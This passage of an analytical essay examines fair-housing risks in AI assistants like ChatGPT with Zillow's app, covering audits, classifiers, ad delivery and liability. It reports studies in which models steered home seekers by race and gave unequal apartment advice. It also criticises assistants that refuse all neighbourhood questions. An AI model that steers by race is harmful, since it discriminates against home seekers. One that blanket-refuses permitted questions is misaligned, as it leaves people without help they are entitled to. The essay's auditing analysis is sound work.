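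A user who has connected Zillow's app might ask ChatGPT for a rental in Denver under $2,000. ChatGPT sends Zillow a request with limited context and no personal information, and Zillow returns listings that appear in the chat. Zillow says the homes come in the same order as on its own site, where the user goes to book a tour or contact an agent.

A listing company could try to balance who sees each home by moving it up or down the ranking. The eligible audience would be the users whose searches matched the home. But many homes would find a tenant before enough people had seen them to measure the balance reliably. If a home had 100 impressions, each equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the split would be more than 5 percentage points from even about 27 percent of the time by chance. The company could instead add up the impressions for all similar homes in a neighbourhood. That would also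 be a better check for steering, which concerns areas more than individual homes.

Inside ChatGPT, this would miss anything that happened before the search. Suppose two users ask for somewhere good for children in Chicago, and ChatGPT searches Zillow for homes on the North Side for the white user and on the South Side for the Black user. Zillow could answer both searches correctly without knowing who the users were. According to Zillow, ChatGPT keeps no record of the homes the Zillow app displayed. OpenAI could compare the searches its model sends, but matching users to the homes they saw would require records from both companies.

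It is also unclear who would be responsible for the result. Zillow writes that it has "100% control over the app experience", which it needs to follow the rules of the databases that supply its listings. According to Real Estate News (2025), the real estate consultant Victor Lund argues that Zillow's licence covers only its own site and mobile apps, and that consumers are "using ChatGPT" with Zillow as a tool. Their dispute is about the right to display listings, but a steering case could depend on the same facts. Because Zillow has claimed full control, it would struggle to blame OpenAI for the homes displayed. OpenAI would also struggle to blame Zillow if ChatGPT had chosen where to search or described the neighbourhoods.

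OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) make the advertiser "solely responsible for each Campaign". This helps OpenAI pass costs to the advertiser, but would not by itself prevent a home seeker from suing OpenAI over how it delivered the ad. If ChatGPT recommends a neighbourhood without using an app or showing an ad, no other company shares the blame. Samad and colleagues point out that real estate agents have specific duties under the Fair Housing Act, while no similar licensing or means of recourse exists for models.

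### Recommendations in free text

When an assistant recommends Hyde Park, there is no eligible audience and no bid to raise, because the recommendation isn't part of an ad campaign. The assistant's developer could count how often it recommends the area to Black and white users, but the two groups may have asked for different things. Forcing the counts to match could mean recommending the neighbourhood to people who can't afford it or who work two hours away.

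A more sensible aim is for identical requests to get the same mix of answers, whoever sends them. The developer could remove names, stated race and stored memories before the model selects an answer, then run paired requests to check that any remaining difference is no larger than the variation between repeats of the same request. But dialect and a current address can still act as proxies for race. The developer could also meet this standard while serving everyone badly, either by giving everyone the list that the worse-served group used to get or by recommending overpriced apartments to everybody.

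Ordinary software can check some requirements before the model sees the options. If a renter can pay at most $2,500, the software removes every home that rents for more, and her race cannot affect that comparison. This would prevent the few violations of requirements that Lo found, but the model would still choose among the remaining homes. When Lo gave GPT-5.6 Luna only suitable apartments, its rent gap was $111 a month with ten apartments and $419 with 80. Software also can't filter for a "safe" area until someone decides how to measure safety. And a neutral filter can have a disparate impact, as the fair housing groups alleged about Redfin's minimum prices.

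A quality floor would prevent some of the bad advice. The software could remove any apartment that another suitable one strictly dominated. For a renter who cared most about rent, it could also make sure the list included the cheapest suitable apartment. Even picking suitable apartments at random would have given an average rent gap of $261, about half of Luna's. But a floor can use only what the database records, so it might remove a quiet, sunny apartment because a dark one next door costs $20 less.

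Applying a floor to neighbourhoods would be riskier. If a developer excluded areas that scored poorly on income and poverty, many mostly Black areas would be excluded, along with the people trying to rent out homes there. Low-income renters would also have few places they could afford.

The assistant could also ask people what they need instead of guessing. Guessing had uneven effects when Samad and colleagues told models to infer each buyer's priorities. For Black buyers, the prompt often weakened the link between a zip code's Black share and how often a model recommended it. For white buyers, it weakened the link with a zip code's white share in some cities and strengthened it in others. For Hispanic buyers, it eliminated steering in Chicago, but in New York and Houston some models went from favouring Hispanic areas to avoiding them.

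An assistant that asks a buyer about her priorities doesn't have to infer them from her ethnicity. It would have to ask everyone the same questions, such as their budget, where they work, how many bedrooms they need and what they would give up for a lower price. Samad and colleagues did not test this approach, but buyers whose prompts stated a budget and a short commute saw little steering outside Houston. A long questionnaire would annoy people who wanted only a few ideas, and if someone answered "a good community", the model would still have to interpret the phrase.

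### Blocking risky language

Zillow built its Fair Housing Classifier to find language that breaks antidiscrimination law. *FairHome* (2024) describes the training data, which has 75,000 examples covering nine protected categories. The labels depend on context, so mentioning a protected trait does not automatically make an example a violation. According to Zillow's *Breaking new ground in generative AI*, the classifier only detects a problem, and developers decide what their assistant does next.

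In ChatGPT, Zillow uses the classifier at two points. It checks what ChatGPT sends to the app. If someone asks for "predominantly Hispanic areas", ChatGPT should then explain the fair housing problem and suggest another wording. Zillow also checks every neighbourhood description that ChatGPT writes for the app, and removes any that calls an area "perfect for" a protected group.

Stevens (2025), testifying to Congress for Zillow, said that 15 real estate platforms, universities and other groups were already using the classifier, which anyone can download. It could catch an assistant that told a Hispanic family they would be happier among Hispanic neighbours. But it checks one piece of text at a time, and steering is often detectable only by comparing what different people are shown. Neither Colpa's list of houses nor Lee's contained any offensive language, so a classifier would probably have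 flagged neither.

### When identity is part of the request

An assistant can turn a wheelchair user's need for a step-free entrance into a search filter that anyone could use. An auditor could then compare her results with those of a user who wants a step-free entrance for a pram. If the wheelchair user gets homes in fewer areas, the entrance requirement can't be the reason. A safeguard that blocked any mention of disability would fail the people it was supposed to protect. Zillow includes requests for accessible homes among the subtler cases it tests.

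An auditor can compare a voucher holder with a renter who has the same maximum rent, but the remedy needs more care because some landlords refuse vouchers even where that is illegal. If the assistant leaves out those landlords' apartments, it saves the voucher holder some wasted calls but helps the landlords discriminate. If it includes them without a warning, she may spend a week being turned away. A reasonable compromise would be to show the apartments, explain that the law protects her and tell her how to report a refusal.

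People also ask for areas by their racial make-up. A Black family may want Black neighbours after being harassed somewhere else, and a recent immigrant may want to live near people who speak her language. Zillow refuses these requests just as it refuses a white buyer's request to avoid Black neighbours. An assistant that answered all three would help the white buyer do that. It could instead offer to search near a particular church, grocery or language school, which may be what the immigrant wanted. That wouldn't fully meet the Black family's request, and a buyer who wanted to avoid a group could use the same search to find areas to rule out.

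Some developers may prefer an assistant that doesn't discuss neighbourhoods at all. If it refuses every question about schools and crime, a paired test will find no gap, but nobody gets any help. Someone moving from another state with no local friends probably loses the most. In its 2026 letter, HUD accepts that agents may discuss both subjects if they do so equally, so a blanket refusal is hard to justify as a precaution against HUD enforcement.

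Lo found no refusals or withheld information in any version of the requests. That is reassuring, but the renters in these requests were asking for apartments that met specific requirements, not for an opinion of an area.

Withholding text can affect some places more than others. If a classifier removed descriptions mentioning a Hispanic community more often than it removed descriptions of white suburbs, homes in Hispanic areas would appear with less information. The same text would be missing for every user, so the auditor would have to compare neighbourhoods as well as users. She should also report how often the assistant gave a useful answer.

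### The case for tailoring

A good estate agent tailors her advice to what each client tells her. An assistant that remembers that someone uses a wheelchair, works nights and dislikes long bus rides can save them hours of searching. A rule requiring identical answers for everyone would prevent this, and would most hurt people who find it hard to describe their needs in a single message.

Some tailoring by race could even improve the average recommendation. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white users, and 60 percent of the Black users and 40 percent of the white users would prefer Elm Park to Riverside. Recommending Elm Park to everyone would suit half of them. Recommending Elm Park to Black users and Riverside to white users would suit 60 percent, but the other 40 percent of each group would get the wrong neighbourhood because of their race. If the assistant asked each user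 what they wanted from a neighbourhood, it could do much better than 60 percent without considering race.

This suggests that an assistant should respond freely to the needs a user expresses but not guess other needs from a protected characteristic. The distinction is not always clear. A stored note that a user attends a Spanish-language church might help the assistant find her a home nearby, or lead it to assume that she wants Hispanic neighbours. The assistant could ask whether she wants to live near the church before using the note.

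### Who could run continuing audits

Developers have the best access, because they can rerun real conversations with different identity cues and see which searches their model sends to an app. Zillow says it keeps a set of fair housing test queries and that its staff have reviewed hundreds of multi-turn instructions likely to produce a violation. Stevens said the company also audits its AI systems periodically. But Zillow's account of these tests doesn't include a failure rate, so home seekers can't judge how well the safeguards work.

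Fair housing groups have less access but more independence, and they know their local markets. Samad and colleagues' study came from the National Fair Housing Alliance's AI lab, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has supported. Foundation money matters more now that HUD has tried to end its grants for private enforcement. To test products instead of models, these groups would need permission to create accounts with invented histories and to send automated requests. They would also need companies to record which version of a product gave each answer.

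Researchers can already run cheap tests through the API, but auditing ads in ChatGPT would be difficult. The method that worked on Facebook began with a voter file. OpenAI lets advertisers upload only first-party data, meaning data they collected themselves, and a state's voter file probably does not qualify. Researchers would also need 25,000 matches, which would take more than 200,000 names at the 12 percent match rate that auditors got on LinkedIn. OpenAI lists impressions and clicks among its reporting metrics, but no breakdown by age, gender or location.

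An auditor might get around this by running the same two ads in separate campaigns, some in mostly Black ZIP codes and some in mostly white ones. If one ad did relatively better in the Black areas, she would have evidence that delivery differed by place, though not that it differed by race. But OpenAI's advertising terms forbid customers to mask their identity, which the fair housing groups did when they set up fake companies to test Facebook. The terms also let customers use reporting data only to measure a campaign and generally prohibit sharing it, so a researcher might need OpenAI's written permission to publish her results.

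Researchers could also study the ads that users receive. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. With chats from volunteers who state their race, researchers could avoid using the voter file or guessing people's race, although volunteers may not be typical users.

Regulators can negotiate access that researchers can't. In Washington, D.C., the attorney general's office worked with Zillow on a filter that removes listing language associated with refusing vouchers. They agreed to a manual review every quarter to find flaws and add phrases, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine and Zillow Partner to Target Discriminatory Online Housing Listings*. A similar agreement for an assistant could require OpenAI and a listing company to give an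 independent auditor matched records of requests, searches and displayed homes, with users' names removed. It could also let fair housing groups place test ads, as Facebook's 2019 settlement did.

The checks would have to continue, because the products keep changing. OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between March and November 2026, including one revision that clarified the rules on housing. Tests like Lo's are cheap enough that an auditor could repeat them whenever a company replaced its model.
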